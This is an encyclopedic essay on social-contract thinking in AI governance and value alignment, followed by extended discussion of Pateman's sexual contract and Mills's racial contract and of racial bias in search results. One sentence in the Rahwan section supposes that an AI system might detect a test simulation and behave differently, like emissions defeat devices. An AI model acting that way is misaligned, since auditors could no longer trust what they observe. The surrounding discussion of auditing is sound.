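# Pateman's Sexual Contract, Mills's Racial Contract and Social-Contract Thinking about AI

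## Social contract theory and its uses in writing about AI

Social contract theory is a family of views in political philosophy which hold that a government has the right to rule, or that a moral rule binds people, because free and equal people have agreed to it or would agree to it. That agreement, actual or imagined, is the social contract. The idea shaped European political thought in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, and John Rawls revived it in the 1970s. Since about 2016, people who write about artificial intelligence (AI) have borrowed it for several purposes. The theory's severe critics include Carole Pateman, who argued in *The Sexual Contract* (1988) that the agreement said to found modern freedom presupposes the subordination of women, and Charles Mills, who made a related argument about race in *The Racial Contract* (1997). How far their arguments apply to AI depends on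 what people who write about AI mean by "social contract", which varies.

### What the contract justifies

Contract theorists try to explain what could make it legitimate for governments to tax, police and punish people who never asked for a government. They usually begin by imagining life without political authority and then work out the terms on which people would give that life up. Anthropology News describes the theorists' shared idea as an agreement individuals make to regulate their coexistence. The theorists differ because they start from different views of human nature.

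In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes thought that people without a common power over them would live in fear of one another, and that they would do best to hand almost all their power to a sovereign who could keep the peace. A weaker arrangement would fail, because "covenants, without the sword, are but words". Subjects owe obedience only as long as the sovereign has the power to protect them.

John Locke argued in 1689 that people have rights to life, liberty and property before any government exists, and that they set one up to secure those rights. Rulers therefore hold power on conditions. They must govern by established, published laws, and legislators who attack the people's rights forfeit their authority.

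In *The Social Contract* (1762), Jean-Jacques Rousseau argued that the social contract should provide more than protection. He held that the people who obey the laws should also make them, and that a law is legitimate when it expresses the "general will", a shared orientation toward the common good rather than a sum of private interests.

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls shifted the question from who may rule to which principles should govern a society's main institutions. The parties to his contract choose from behind a veil of ignorance. They do not know their own class, talents or idea of a good life, so they cannot design the rules to favor themselves. He argued that they would secure equal basic liberties and fair equality of opportunity, and would accept inequalities of wealth only where these benefit the worst-off.

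### Kinds of consent

*AI and the Social Contract* (Chung and Schiff 2025) sorts consent into three kinds. Explicit consent is spoken or signed, as in an oath of citizenship. Tacit consent is inferred from conduct. Locke thought that a person who merely travels on a country's roads has accepted its laws for the time being. Hypothetical consent is the agreement people would give under specified conditions, such as Rawls's veil of ignorance, whether or not they ever gave it.

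Each kind of consent faces an objection. Hardly anyone has explicitly consented to the state they were born in. David Hume gave the classic reply to tacit consent in 1748. A poor labourer who knows no foreign language and has no savings, he argued, does not consent to a government by staying put, any more than a man carried aboard a ship in his sleep consents to the captain's rule. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected to hypothetical consent in the 1970s, arguing that an agreement nobody made cannot bind anybody. Most defenders of Rawls grant this and say that the imagined agreement is a way of finding out which rules people have good reason to accept, rather than a source of obligation like a promise. This reply is fair, but it makes the result depend entirely on how the choosers and their circumstances are described, which gives whoever writes the description a large say in the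 result.

### Bargains and agreements among equals

Contract theorists also disagree about the kind of agreement that counts. Contractarians hold that rules are justified by a bargain among people who each pursue their own advantage. This view comes from Hobbes, and its best-known modern statement is David Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* (1986). On this view, people accept limits on what they may do because they benefit from cooperation, and what each can claim depends on what each contributes. Contractualists hold that rules are justified if people who treat one another as equals could agree to them, or could not reasonably reject them. T. M. Scanlon gave this view its name. Rawls is also a contractualist in this sense, since his veil of ignorance removes every bargaining advantage.

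The difference matters most for people who have nothing to bargain with. *Introducing Intelligence Age* (Ball 2026) describes how ordinary people could lose their bargaining power, though it doesn't use the words "social contract". Dean Ball, who works on the Strategic Futures team at the AI company OpenAI and was writing in a personal capacity, argues that rulers have always depended on the cooperation of soldiers, officials and taxpayers. If machines can fight, administer and produce the revenue, rulers may no longer need "a society-wide bargain", and ordinary people may lose their political influence. A strict contractarian would have to conclude that their claims shrink with their bargaining power, while a contractualist would say that the state owes them the same justification as before, though they would have fewer ways to obtain it.

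Writers on AI often ignore this distinction. Chung and Schiff apply "contractarian" to the whole tradition from Hobbes to Rawls, and others call Rawls's theory contractarian. An author's description of the parties is a safer guide than the label.

### A settlement over work, tax and welfare

In politics and policy, "social contract" commonly means the existing arrangement between a state and its people. The NYU Center on International Cooperation (2021) describes it as a tacit agreement in which the state provides protection and services and citizens comply in exchange. In *What We Owe Each Other*, the economist Minouche Shafik (2021) similarly uses the phrase for the norms and rules by which collective institutions operate. The book recommends basic health care, a minimum state pension, unemployment insurance and retraining. These uses concern who gets what and who carries which risks, rather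 than the philosophical question of why anyone should obey.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, uses the phrase "social contract" in this way. In his 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, he expected whole classes of jobs to disappear while the world grew much richer, and predicted that people "probably won't adopt a new social contract all at once" but that gradual changes would add up to something big. According to Rediff (2025), OpenAI thought it possible in November 2025 that "the fundamental socioeconomic contract will have to change". Altman was more urgent in an interview that Axios published on 6 April 2026, excerpted in AllSides' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), where he compared the scale of change needed to the Progressive Era of the early 1900s and the New Deal of the 1930s. Axios paraphrased him as saying that "America needs a new social contract".

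OpenAI released a policy paper on the same day. In its announcement, *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), the company calls its ideas "intentionally early and exploratory" and invites others to refine, challenge or choose among them "through the democratic process". Gardels, in *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age*, reproduces long passages of the paper, in which OpenAI credits the Progressive Era and the New Deal with having "helped modernize the social contract" through labour protections, safety standards, social safety nets and wider access to education. OpenAI's three aims for the transition to superintelligence are to share prosperity broadly, mitigate risks, and democratise access and agency. By superintelligence it means AI that outperforms the smartest humans even when those humans have AI to help them.

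The main economic proposal is a Public Wealth Fund that would invest in AI companies and the wider economy and could pay the returns directly to citizens. OpenAI leaves open how to finance it. Gardels notes that Altman has elsewhere suggested an annual tax on companies above a certain size, set at 2.5 per cent of market value and payable in shares. The Decoder's *Less work, equal pay* gives the fullest account of OpenAI's other proposals. OpenAI favours higher taxes on capital gains at the top, corporate taxes on sustained returns from AI and taxes related to automated labour, partly because programmes such as Social Security need a tax base that does not shrink with employment. Employers and unions would pilot a 32-hour week at full pay and keep it if productivity held up. Unemployment benefits, cash assistance and training vouchers would expand automatically once indicators of disruption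 crossed set thresholds, and the expansion would end when conditions settled.

Two further proposals go beyond money. OpenAI expects people who lose their jobs to AI to find work in childcare, elder care, education and health, and it suggests a "family benefit" that would treat care as economically valuable work, which people could combine with part-time jobs or study. It also wants the public to have structured ways to influence alignment, the work of making AI systems behave in line with human intentions or values, so that engineers and executives do not define it "behind closed doors".

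*Forging a New AGI Social Contract*, the introduction to an anthology on artificial general intelligence, takes a similar approach to OpenAI's. It describes the threatened contract as an economic bargain that ties work to income, security and opportunity. None of this literature relies much on consent in the philosopher's sense. The New Deal, for example, came out of elections, legislation and organised labour. Calling it a contract means that the outcome was broadly accepted, but does not explain why it bound those who had opposed it.

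### A standard for legitimate governance

Iyad Rahwan, then at the MIT Media Lab, used "social contract" in its older and more demanding sense. In *Society-in-the-Loop*, a preprint later published in a journal in 2018, Rahwan (2017) proposed an "algorithmic social contract", a pact between human stakeholders, mediated by machines. He started from the human in the loop, a familiar engineering arrangement in which a person watches an automated system, corrects its errors and answers for the harm it does. Rahwan thought this was adequate where everybody shares the goal. For example, passengers and crew all want the autopilot to land the plane safely, so one competent pilot can supervise it for everyone.

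That arrangement breaks down when a system, such as the software for a fleet of self-driving cars or a news filter, affects millions of people who want different things. Rahwan held that society must then agree on how to trade off values such as security and privacy, or rival definitions of fairness, and on how to distribute benefits and burdens. If driverless cars make roads safer, for example, society must decide how much of the gain should go to passengers and how much to pedestrians. An expert supervisor cannot settle these questions alone, because they are not questions of expertise. Rahwan summarized the proposal as an equation: society-in-the-loop equals human-in-the-loop plus the social contract.

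Rahwan then listed ways to "program, debug, and monitor" such a contract. Surveys can collect people's expectations; Rahwan and colleagues had by then gathered over 30 million decisions about dilemmas facing autonomous cars. Methods from computational social choice, the study of how to combine many people's preferences, can help with negotiation. Independent auditors can test how algorithms behave, but they would have to test them in real conditions, since a system might detect a simulation and behave differently, much as some car makers' "defeat devices" cheated emissions tests. The journalist Walter Lippmann had worried that the public knows too little to decide technical policy, and Rahwan replied that experts can inform a society's values but cannot dictate them.

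The comparison with government makes this a standard of legitimacy. Rahwan treats algorithms that control important parts of people's lives as sovereigns of a kind, whether or not a state operates them, and wants them to be accountable to the people they govern, as a state should be. The article's weakness is that it shifts between treating the contract as Rousseau's general will and as a stable outcome of social evolution. An evolutionary account can explain why an arrangement lasts, but a lasting arrangement may still be unjust. Rahwan also gives no rule for deciding who counts as a stakeholder or what should happen when negotiation fails. Chung and Schiff have since assessed AI governance against five contract theorists separately.

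### A method for choosing an AI system's values

Other writers use the contract as a procedure. They specify a fair situation of choice, work out or observe what people choose in it, and build the answer into a machine. Rahwan reports an early example by Derek Leben, who in 2017 proposed a Rawlsian algorithm for cars that cannot avoid hurting someone. For every manoeuvre open to the car, the software would identify the person who would fare worst, then choose the manoeuvre whose worst-off person does best, a rule known as maximin. Leben argued that people who did not know whether they were the passenger or the pedestrian would choose this rule.

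People behind the veil of ignorance might not choose maximin. Suppose that braking in a straight line gives the passenger a 95 per cent chance of survival and the pedestrian 30 per cent, while swerving gives them 60 and 55. Maximin favours swerving because the person worse off then has a 55 per cent chance rather than 30. But someone equally likely to be either person has a 62.5 per cent chance of surviving if the car brakes and 57.5 per cent if it swerves, so a purely self-interested chooser would have it brake. The economist John Harsanyi raised this objection to Rawls in the 1970s, arguing that rational people in this imaginary position would maximise the average. Rawls replied that people in that position have no basis for assigning probabilities and would not gamble with their whole lives.

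In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice* (2023), Laura Weidinger and colleagues report five studies with 2,508 participants in all. Participants considered or played a game in which members of a group harvest trees, some from dense fields and others from sparse ones, with help from an AI assistant. They chose the assistant's principle, which was either to raise the group's total harvest, mostly by helping those in the dense fields, or to give priority to the worst-off. Some participants knew their own position when they chose, while others chose behind the veil of ignorance, without knowing it.

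Participants behind the veil chose to prioritise the worst-off more often than those who knew their position. They also explained their choices in terms of fairness more often, without prompting, and were more likely to stand by them later, when they knew their position and some had a selfish reason to change their minds. Neither attitudes to risk nor political preferences adequately explained the difference. This suggests that participants were not simply protecting themselves against bad luck, which bears on Harsanyi's objection, but it cannot show that the principle they chose is just. Participants also had only two principles to choose from, and the experiment's veil hid only their position in a small game, which is much less than Rawls's veil conceals.

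Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind and one of the experimenters, had argued for Rawlsian principles more directly in *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence* (2022). Rawls's principles apply to the "basic structure", the main institutions that distribute rights and opportunities. Gabriel argued that the principles extend to AI systems that shape how those institutions work, as some now do in allocating benefits or credit. He held that such systems should be open to public justification, support citizens' rights and produce fair outcomes, with particular attention to the worst-off. These requirements test the legitimacy of institutions as much as they specify a machine's values, so Gabriel's argument falls between Rahwan's project and Leben's. A more recent proposal, resource-rational contractualism, would have AI systems approximate the agreements people would reach.

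### Objections that do not carry over

Critics of OpenAI's paper mostly questioned the company's motives and seriousness. Goldman (2026), in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big that we need a 'New Deal'*, quotes the policy researcher Anton Leicht, who called the paper "comms work to provide cover for regulatory nihilism". Lucia Velasco, an economist at the Inter-American Development Bank, pointed out that OpenAI has the greatest interest in the outcome of the discussion. Even if both are right, a wealth fund may still be a good idea, and their criticisms don't bear on whether Rahwan's standard is sound or whether people behind a veil favour the worst-off. Velasco's complaint even depends on a standard of legitimacy, namely that a company should not set the terms of a settlement from which it stands to gain.

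An objection to one use of the social contract need not apply to the others. Harsanyi's argument, if it succeeds, undermines Leben's algorithm but not the four-day week. Dworkin's point that imaginary agreements do not bind is a problem for anyone who claims that the public has in effect consented to an AI system, but not for Weidinger and colleagues, who were looking for a fair way to choose a principle. Pateman and Mills challenged a different assumption, that the people who make the contract are free and equal to begin with.

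## Pateman's argument that the social contract rests on a sexual contract

In *The Sexual Contract*, the British political theorist Carole Pateman argues that political theorists have told only half the story of the social contract. She describes the original agreement as a "sexual-social pact". In the social half, men give up the insecure freedom of the state of nature for equal freedom under law. In the sexual half, which she calls the sexual contract, the same men secure political right over women, including orderly access to women's bodies. Pateman holds that men's civil freedom depends on this suppressed half.

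Pateman treats the original contract as a political fiction, as do most readers of Hobbes and Locke. She takes the fiction seriously because contract theorists ask people to regard their own society as if it had begun in an agreement, which makes everyday contracts such as marriage and employment look like further exercises of the same freedom. She therefore both reinterprets the classic texts and attacks contract itself as a way of creating social relationships. Several critics accept much of her reinterpretation but reject her attack on contract.

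### The father's rule and the husband's

In the seventeenth century Sir Robert Filmer defended absolute monarchy by arguing that political power is fatherly power and originates in a father's capacity to beget children. Locke and the other contract theorists answered that people are naturally free and equal. If so, only an adult's own agreement can justify another person's rule over them, and God's will, force, custom or superior birth cannot. Historians of ideas usually present this as the defeat of patriarchy.

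Pateman thinks the account is correct but incomplete, because it takes "patriarchy" to mean only the rule of fathers. A man becomes a father only after he has had sexual access to a woman, so in her view the husband's right comes before the father's, and the contract theorists did not challenge the husband's right. The sons threw off their father's authority but kept the authority of husbands for themselves. She calls modern patriarchy "fraternal" because women are subordinate to men as men.

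The image of the rebellious sons comes from Freud, who told of brothers who together killed a father who kept all the women for himself. Anderson (1990), in *Women and Contracts*, complains that Pateman never makes clear whether Freud's tale completes the contract theorists' story or exposes their hidden motives. Anderson also points out that these theorists expected most women to marry but did not generally try to guarantee every man a woman. That is a fair objection to Pateman's claim about sexual access, for which her evidence is thin. Her claim about the husband's authority is better supported, since the contract theorists discuss it openly.

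### Hobbes, Locke and Rousseau on wives

Hobbes is a difficult case for Pateman's argument because he held that men and women are equal by nature. In his state of nature there are no marriage laws and nobody can be certain who a child's father is, so authority over the child belongs to the mother, who can choose whether to feed it or abandon it. In civil society, however, husbands rule wives. To explain the change, Pateman turns to Hobbes's definition of a family, which includes a man and his children, servants, or both, but no wife. Hobbes also counted submission at the point of a sword as valid consent. Pateman infers that by the time men make the social contract, they must have conquered the women, who entered these families as servants. She reasons that free and equal women would never have agreed to a pact that put them under men. Once the men have founded the state, they write the law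 of marriage, and conquest is no longer necessary.

Pateman suggests that men always win, even if the sexes are equal, because a woman who keeps her baby has two people to defend and so becomes slightly easier to defeat. But she recognizes that Hobbes's individuals care only about their own safety, so none of them would take on a baby, and the first generation would be the last. Anderson adds that Hobbes gives no reason to think that all widows, unmarried women and women who had conquered households of their own would end up under a man. Hobbes even allowed that women had founded some states. The universal conquest of women is thus Pateman's own addition, made to fill a gap in Hobbes's account. Her need to add it shows that Hobbes had no good explanation of why husbands rule, but it doesn't show that his theory requires them to rule.

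Pateman argues that Locke treats women as natural subordinates and places their subordination outside politics, where nobody has to justify it. Locke looks more favourable to women because he says that mothers share authority over children, a wife may own property, and a couple may separate once they have brought up their children and settled the inheritance. But he also says that when spouses disagree about their common affairs, someone must decide, and he gives the decision to the husband as "the abler and the stronger". He calls this power conjugal rather than political because it does not extend to life and death, which Pateman regards as a change of label.

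Anderson disputes this reading. Locke remarked in the *First Treatise* that if women were subject by nature, a queen could not rule, and that if a husband's authority were political, she would lose her sovereignty when she married. Anderson concludes that Locke's women have the same natural liberties as men and come under a husband's authority only by consenting to marry, which is prudent because of their supposed weakness. This is the better reading, since it explains why Locke needed a marriage contract at all. But it doesn't improve the position of wives much, because the contract still gives the husband the final say in every disagreement, and Anderson agrees with Pateman that Locke gave patriarchy a new justification.

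Rousseau's views on women are less open to dispute. He thought that women lack the rational self-restraint that citizens need, that civil order depends on the husband's authority, and that a woman is subject all her life to a man or to men's opinions. Yet Pateman observes that he was also the only classic contract theorist who flatly rejected slavery and every contract that resembled it, except the sexual contract. This exception undermines his starting point. Anderson asks why, if men may rule women by nature, a king may not rule his subjects by nature.

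### How women enter civil society

The theorists thus exclude women from the original contract, Hobbes through conquest and the others through natural difference. Yet they also assume that women will marry, and marriage begins with a contract. Pateman asks how people who lack the capacity to make contracts can be required to make this one. She answers that the original contract is partly an agreement about women, who are its subject rather than parties to it. The marriage contract then brings each woman into civil society under a man's authority, so the theorists need her to be capable of consenting to marriage even though they otherwise treat her as incapable of consent.

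Anderson explains why they could not drop the requirement. A state claims authority over everyone in its territory, but women had not themselves consented to it, so its authority over them had to come through their husbands. This fails on Locke's own terms. Locke gives the husband only limited powers, and the wife keeps her natural right to defend herself and to enforce the law of nature. The husband cannot hand over to the state liberties he does not have. If he did have them, his power would be political, and the line between household and government would disappear.

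Anderson cites the historian Gordon Schochet, who showed that the parties to the classic contract were heads of households, and that adult servants and apprentices, like women, entered it indirectly, through their masters. This complicates Pateman's claim that sexual difference marks the boundary between freedom and subjection. But a male servant could hope to set up his own household, whereas a woman who married moved from one man's household to another's.

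### The private sphere

Pateman argues that later theorists rarely mentioned this plain contradiction because of the division between public and private life. "Civil society" at first means the whole order that replaces the state of nature. Later, "civil" comes to mean only the public part, with its laws, markets and equal citizens, and the household seems natural rather than political. Liberals and socialists then argue about private enterprise and the state, which are both in the public part, and ignore the household. Pateman insists that the sexual contract also extends beyond the home. Men keep their standing as they move between the two spheres, and employers treat women at work as actual or future wives.

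Pateman extends the charge to Rawls. Rawls's parties behind the veil of ignorance have no bodies and do not know their sex, yet he also describes them as "heads of families", which she takes to mean men who represent their wives. Anderson replies that Pateman has mistaken a device for a theory of what people are, and that Rawls required only that the parties care about later generations. But Anderson concedes that Rawls wrongly left the division of work at home outside political scrutiny. Susan Moller Okin, a political philosopher, drew a more hopeful conclusion from the same omission in *Justice, Gender, and the Family* (1989). She argued that people who really did not know whether they would be women would examine the family first and would reject an arrangement that left wives poor and dependent. Okin thus sees the veil as a good tool that Rawls failed to apply to the family. Pateman's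 history cannot refute this, because a method with patriarchal origins may still yield conclusions that its inventors would have disliked.

### Property in the person

The second level of the argument would apply even if every classic theorist had included women. It begins with Locke's idea that every man has "a Property in his own Person". On this view, people own their strength, skills and bodies much as they own a cart, and may hire them out. Pateman calls this idea "property in the person" and regards it as a political fiction.

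Pateman argues that I cannot hand over my capacity to work as I would hand over goods. If I sell you a sack of corn, I give it to you and we part, each as free as before. But you can use my capacity to work only if I turn up and do what you want done, so you acquire the right to tell me what to do. A contract over property in the person therefore exchanges obedience for something else, such as wages, keep or protection, and the exchange lasts as long as the relationship does. Pateman calls the result civil subordination, a relation of command and obedience that a contract creates and presents as free.

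Pateman's argument goes further than the usual complaint about unfair bargains. She agrees that poverty pushes people into bad contracts and that employers and husbands exploit those who sign. But she thinks contract would not "become attractive to feminists or socialists" even if nobody were under any pressure, because exploitation is possible only where one party already has the right to command. Some modern libertarians support her point by accepting that a free person may sell himself into lifelong service. Pateman calls this the civil slave contract and describes it as an employment contract without an end date.

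Pateman also cites the economist James Buchanan, who tried to derive a social contract without assuming that people start as equals. In one of his cases, the strong seize the goods of the weak, and both sides then agree to stop fighting. Under the agreement, the weak work and the strong leave them a little more than bare subsistence. Buchanan admitted that this resembles a slave contract. Pateman takes it as proof that only the assumption of natural equality keeps the original contract from becoming a slave contract.

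Anderson accepts Pateman's attack on the self-owning individual but says that Pateman applies it too broadly. Theories that start from self-owners and markets are vulnerable to it, and Anderson counts Gauthier's among them. Rawls and Scanlon do not start there, so the argument damages contractarianism but leaves contractualism largely intact. People can also sign a contract without adopting a libertarian theory of contract. Two people may bind themselves to a shared life without either of them thinking of it as a trade in exclusive rights.

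### Marriage and employment

Pateman's clearest case is coverture, the common-law doctrine that merged a wife's legal person into her husband's. In *Le contrat social contre les femmes*, a 2011 review of the book's French translation, Garrau reports Pateman as saying that until 1882 in Britain, wives owned nothing of their own and had to submit to their husbands' will, and some husbands put their wives up for auction. Pateman compares the wife's position to the "civil death" of the slave. A woman consented to become a wife, but the law set the terms of marriage and the couple could not negotiate them. Traces of coverture survived into the 1980s, when Pateman was writing and some jurisdictions still did not recognise rape within marriage.

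Some feminists concluded that marriage should become a proper contract, with terms that the spouses set for themselves. Pateman rejects this because it would treat sexual access as one more piece of property to trade. Anderson also thinks it naive, but more because of habits that a contract in perfectly neutral language would leave in place than because of the nature of contract. Women learn not to bargain hard for themselves. A husband who gives up part of his career to look after children earns gratitude that a wife who does the same does not, because people compare each of them with others of their own sex. And where custom has men propose and women accept, options that only the woman would have suggested never come up.

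Employment is a harder case for Pateman's argument, because workers can resign and most of the law treats them as their employers' equals. Pateman relies on the economist Ronald Coase, who observed that an employee changes departments because he is told to, not because he has struck a new bargain. One contract replaces many, and it sets only the limits within which the employer may give orders. Pateman adds that "worker" has traditionally meant a man with a wife at home to cook, clean and raise children, so the employment contract presupposes the marriage contract.

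Anderson objects that plumbers, academics, actors and athletes all hire out their abilities, and few of them are victims. A self-employed plumber is a weak counterexample because he sells a repair and decides how to do it. The academic is a better one. Pateman could reply with John Stuart Mill's remark, which she quoted in a 2017 conversation about her book, that many husbands behave very well but marriage gave every husband the power to behave badly. Similarly, an employer who seldom gives orders still has the right to give them. But this reply does not show which of these powers are unjust, and Anderson is right that the answer depends on the particular job, the law and the worker's bargaining power.

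In *Justice Interruptus*, the critical theorist Fraser (1997) considers how wages affect workers' lives outside the workplace. She grants that labour cannbe detached from the worker, but recalls the young women who left American farms for mill towns in the early nineteenth century. On the farm they had no limit on their hours and were under their parents' constant watch. In the mill they had a boss, but his authority ended with the shift and they had their own money, so Fraser argues that the employment contract liberated them. Fraser also thinks Pateman is too lenient on capitalism. If the problem were that bosses command workers, democracy inside each firm would solve it. But profit would still determine what society produces, and people who care for children would still have little time for meetings.

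Pateman treats prostitution and surrogate motherhood as further contracts of the same kind. She argues that the client cannot use a prostitute's body in her absence, and that the surrogate counts as a neutral "individual" even though only a woman can provide the service. Fraser doubts that the client gains much command, since the encounter is short and the parties often agree in advance what he will get. She suggests that he buys a staged version of mastery, and that the harm lies in what people learn from the performance about women in general. Other feminists accused Pateman of contempt for prostitutes. Pateman replied in her preface to the 2018 edition that her arguments all concern institutions, which people can reform, and not individuals.

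### Male dominance after the reforms

The most damaging criticism of the book is that it explains too little about the present. Wives in Britain, Australia and the United States, the countries Pateman had in mind, no longer owe their husbands obedience in law. Fraser therefore prefers Okin's explanation of why marriages remain unequal, which doesn't require husbands to have a right to command their wives. Women expect to do most of the childcare and so invest less in careers, and the jobs open to them pay less. A wife therefore has more to lose than her husband if the marriage ends, which gives her less say while it lasts. Fraser also finds it circular to explain some husbands' violence by "male sex-right", since this comes close to assuming the violence it should explain. People do associate masculinity with mastery and femininity with submission, but these meanings compete with others,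 including the ideal of marriage between companions.

The sociologist Petra Bueskens defends, against much feminist social theory, Pateman's historical claim that liberal democracy depended on keeping women out of the category of "the individual". But she argues that Pateman's warnings about contract lose much of their force now that women normally live as individuals in their own right. In her view, the warnings still help to explain why women's position is contradictory, and the sexual contract has developed in ways that its first authors did not foresee.

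Pateman has conceded some facts but changed little of her thesis. In her 2018 preface she accepts that women have become formally equal citizens and that the male breadwinner is vanishing, but she points out that domestic violence remains endemic, that women earn less than men and do more of the housework, and that harassment at work continues. In the 2017 conversation she said that she had not changed her mind about any of the major things in the book. She also corrected two misreadings, explaining that the sexual contract does not come before the social contract, since both are parts of one story, and that a marriage between two people makes no sense apart from the institution that defines "husband" and "wife". The second point partly answers Fraser, who had accused her of looking only at pairs of individuals. But Okin's account explains unequal pay and housework without any contract of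 subjection. These facts show that men's advantages have survived legal equality, which Fraser and Okin never denied, but they do not show that contract sustains those advantages.

### A way out of the contract

Anderson complains that Pateman attacks contract theory without saying what should replace it, and holds that a theory is fully refuted only when someone produces a better one. This standard is too strict, since one can show that a bridge is unsafe without designing another. Garrau reports a sharper objection from the sociologist Mitchell Dean, who called it "Pateman's dilemma". Pateman wants women's subordination to end, but she distrusts the reforms that did most to reduce it, because women won them in the language of contract and individual rights. If those reforms only made women into copies of men, it is hard to see what she thinks the reformers should have done instead. In the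 book's closing pages, she mentions other forms of free agreement and calls for political creativity, but doesn't go into detail.

Pateman's later work on a basic income is more definite. She first took up the idea in 1988 and developed it in the 2000s. The proposal is for the government to pay every adult citizen a regular sum, enough for a modest but decent life, whether or not they have a job. Her main reason is that people could then refuse or leave relationships in which someone else governs them. Wives have historically lacked their own income and depended on a husband's generosity. With a basic income, a woman could leave a violent man, and a worker could turn down the worst jobs. It would also recognise unpaid care for children or elderly relatives as work. Pateman doubts that paid employment prepares people for democratic citizenship, since most of it consists of following instructions.

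The proposal works by giving people the power to leave, which Okin emphasised, so she and Pateman are closer on the practical question than their theories suggest. An employer whose staff can afford to quit has reason to command them more gently, but he keeps the right to command those who stay. The payment also would not change who does the housework, and some feminists fear that it would encourage women to stay at home and do more of it.

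## Mills's racial contract and the dispute over keeping the idea of contract

Pateman wanted to abandon the idea of contract, but Charles Mills, who modelled *The Racial Contract* (1997) on her book, wanted to keep it and use it against racial domination. Mills took a degree in physics before turning to philosophy, and died in 2021 (McKittrick-Sweitzer, *Mills, Charles*, 2022). *Contract and Domination* (Pateman and Mills, 2007) opens with a dialogue in which Mills recalls that he counted as "brown" in Jamaica, where he grew up in a middle-class family, and became black only in the United States. His experience fits his theory that political arrangements create races.

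### What Mills took from Pateman

Mills took from Pateman the idea that the agreement among free and equal people hides another agreement, which some people make about others. In *Social Contracts of Exploitation*, an excerpt from the first chapter of *The Racial Contract*, he defines the racial contract as a set of formal and informal agreements by which people who count as white class everyone else as "subpersons" of lower moral standing. The rules whites observe among themselves then apply only in part or not at all to non-whites, whose labour, land and resources whites can exploit. Mills says that all whites benefit from the contract, though some do not sign it.

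The sexual and racial contracts are alike but work differently. In *What can social contracts do and what can radical democrats do without*, Lee points out that the sexual contract depends on women's consent, because a wife's subordination looks free only if she has agreed to marry. The racial contract excludes non-whites and hardly needs their agreement. Lee adds that Pateman focuses on the right to command, while Mills focuses on a ranking of human beings throughout law, morality and the economy.

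The sexual contract reshapes men's much older rule over women, whereas the racial contract creates the racial groups it ranks. On Mills's account, Europeans at first divided the world into Christians and heathens. But a heathen could convert, and race gradually replaced religion as the mark of inferior status.

Pateman treats the original contract as a fiction, but Mills says that the racial contract "has the best claim to being an actual historical fact", and he cites documents that he sorts into contracts of expropriation, slavery and colonial rule. In the Treaty of Tordesillas (1494), Spain and Portugal divided the world between them. Spanish conquerors read Native Americans a long statement, the *Requerimiento*, in a language they did not understand, and held that they could lawfully make war on those who failed to accept it. In the *Dred Scott* case of 1857, the US chief justice wrote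 that black people had had "no rights which the white man was bound to respect". The French imperial theorist Jules Harmand described colonial rule as an implicit contract, in which the conquered promise obedience if the conqueror proves worthy of it.

These documents show that European states openly ranked peoples and wrote the ranking into law, but not that the states made an agreement in the ordinary sense, since the documents span four centuries and the states were often at war with one another. Mills grants that no single act counts as signing the contract. After J. L. A. Garcia wrote about "the racial contract hypothesis" in 2001, Mills titled his reply "The racial contract as methodology (not hypothesis)". The contract is easier to defend as a methodology, because it is then a way of organising the history rather than an event in it. In *The domination contract*, Mills (2013) likewise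 says that such a model complements research into the causes of oppression and cannot replace it.

### The political, moral and epistemological parts

In the classic theories, everybody begins in the state of nature and then leaves it. In the political part of Mills's racial contract, white settlers already belong to a society when they arrive, and they declare that the people they meet live in a state of nature and cannot leave it by their own efforts. In colonies with large populations, the Europeans admitted that societies already existed but called them stagnant or childlike and appointed themselves guardians. Part of the resulting state's job is to maintain this racial ranking, so it is not neutral among its subjects.

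The moral part of the racial contract restricts natural freedom and equality to whites. Mills therefore rejects the common view that racism was a departure from Enlightenment ideals. He thinks most European philosophers took the restriction for granted when they wrote about "all men". Some slave codes, for example, forbade abusing slaves but still treated owning them as acceptable.

Mills's most original addition is the epistemological part of the contract, which he describes as an agreement to misinterpret the world. Under this agreement, whites learn to see racial matters wrongly, and religious or academic authorities assure them that they see correctly. One of his examples is the literature on the "European miracle", Europe's rise to world dominance. Historians no longer explain it by biological superiority, but Mills complains that many still credit European rationality and inventiveness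 and say little about conquest and slavery. He called this an "epistemology of ignorance" and later "white ignorance", the socially produced failure to know the facts of racial domination.

### White ignorance and search engines

Google presents its search engine as a neutral guide to relevant information, which makes it a good test of Mills's concept of white ignorance. In 2024 the philosopher Joshua Habgood-Coote argued that the search engine is part of the system of white ignorance. He built on two scholars who had already drawn on Mills. Jessie Daniels had described "cloaked" websites, run by white supremacists who hide their identity, in 2009, and Safiya Noble had analysed a series of search results in *Algorithms of Oppression* (2018). Habgood-Coote repeated several of Noble's searches in 2022.

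| Search | Earlier results | Results in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| "Black girls" | 2011–12: pornographic sites and adverts | Mostly pages relevant to black teenagers; in French, about half the first page was pornographic |
| "black on white crimes" | 2015: cloaked sites with false accounts of who commits violent crime | No cloaked sites; several pages debunking the claims |
| "unprofessional hair" (images) | 2016: black women, while "professional hair" gave white women | Articles about the biased results, mixed with pictures of black women; French results much like those of 2016 |
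| "why are Black women so" (suggested endings) | 2013: "angry", "loud", "mean", "attractive" | None on Google; "masculine", "sassy" and "obese" on Bing |

Habgood-Coote compares a search engine to a library catalogue. A shelf marked "Britain" that held only books about England would mislead readers even if every book were accurate. Similarly, a page of links can distort a subject without containing a false sentence. Search engines can also spread falsehoods, as they did when they ranked cloaked sites highly, and their autocomplete suggestions steer people towards certain questions.

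He rejects the idea that the results were glitches, because similar ones turned up for several racial groups and kept reappearing after local repairs. He puts only part of the blame on users, because Google chose to let advertising and search optimisation (techniques for getting a page ranked higher) influence what people see.

Habgood-Coote admits that Noble's method of closely reading a few results favours depth over breadth. Only a larger quantitative study could show how many people saw such pages, and he offers his own searches only as some corroboration. His searches also predate the spread of AI-written answers in search engines, so they are a poor guide to what people see now. The evidence shows that the failures outlasted piecemeal fixes, at least until 2022, but it is less clear that white ignorance explains them.

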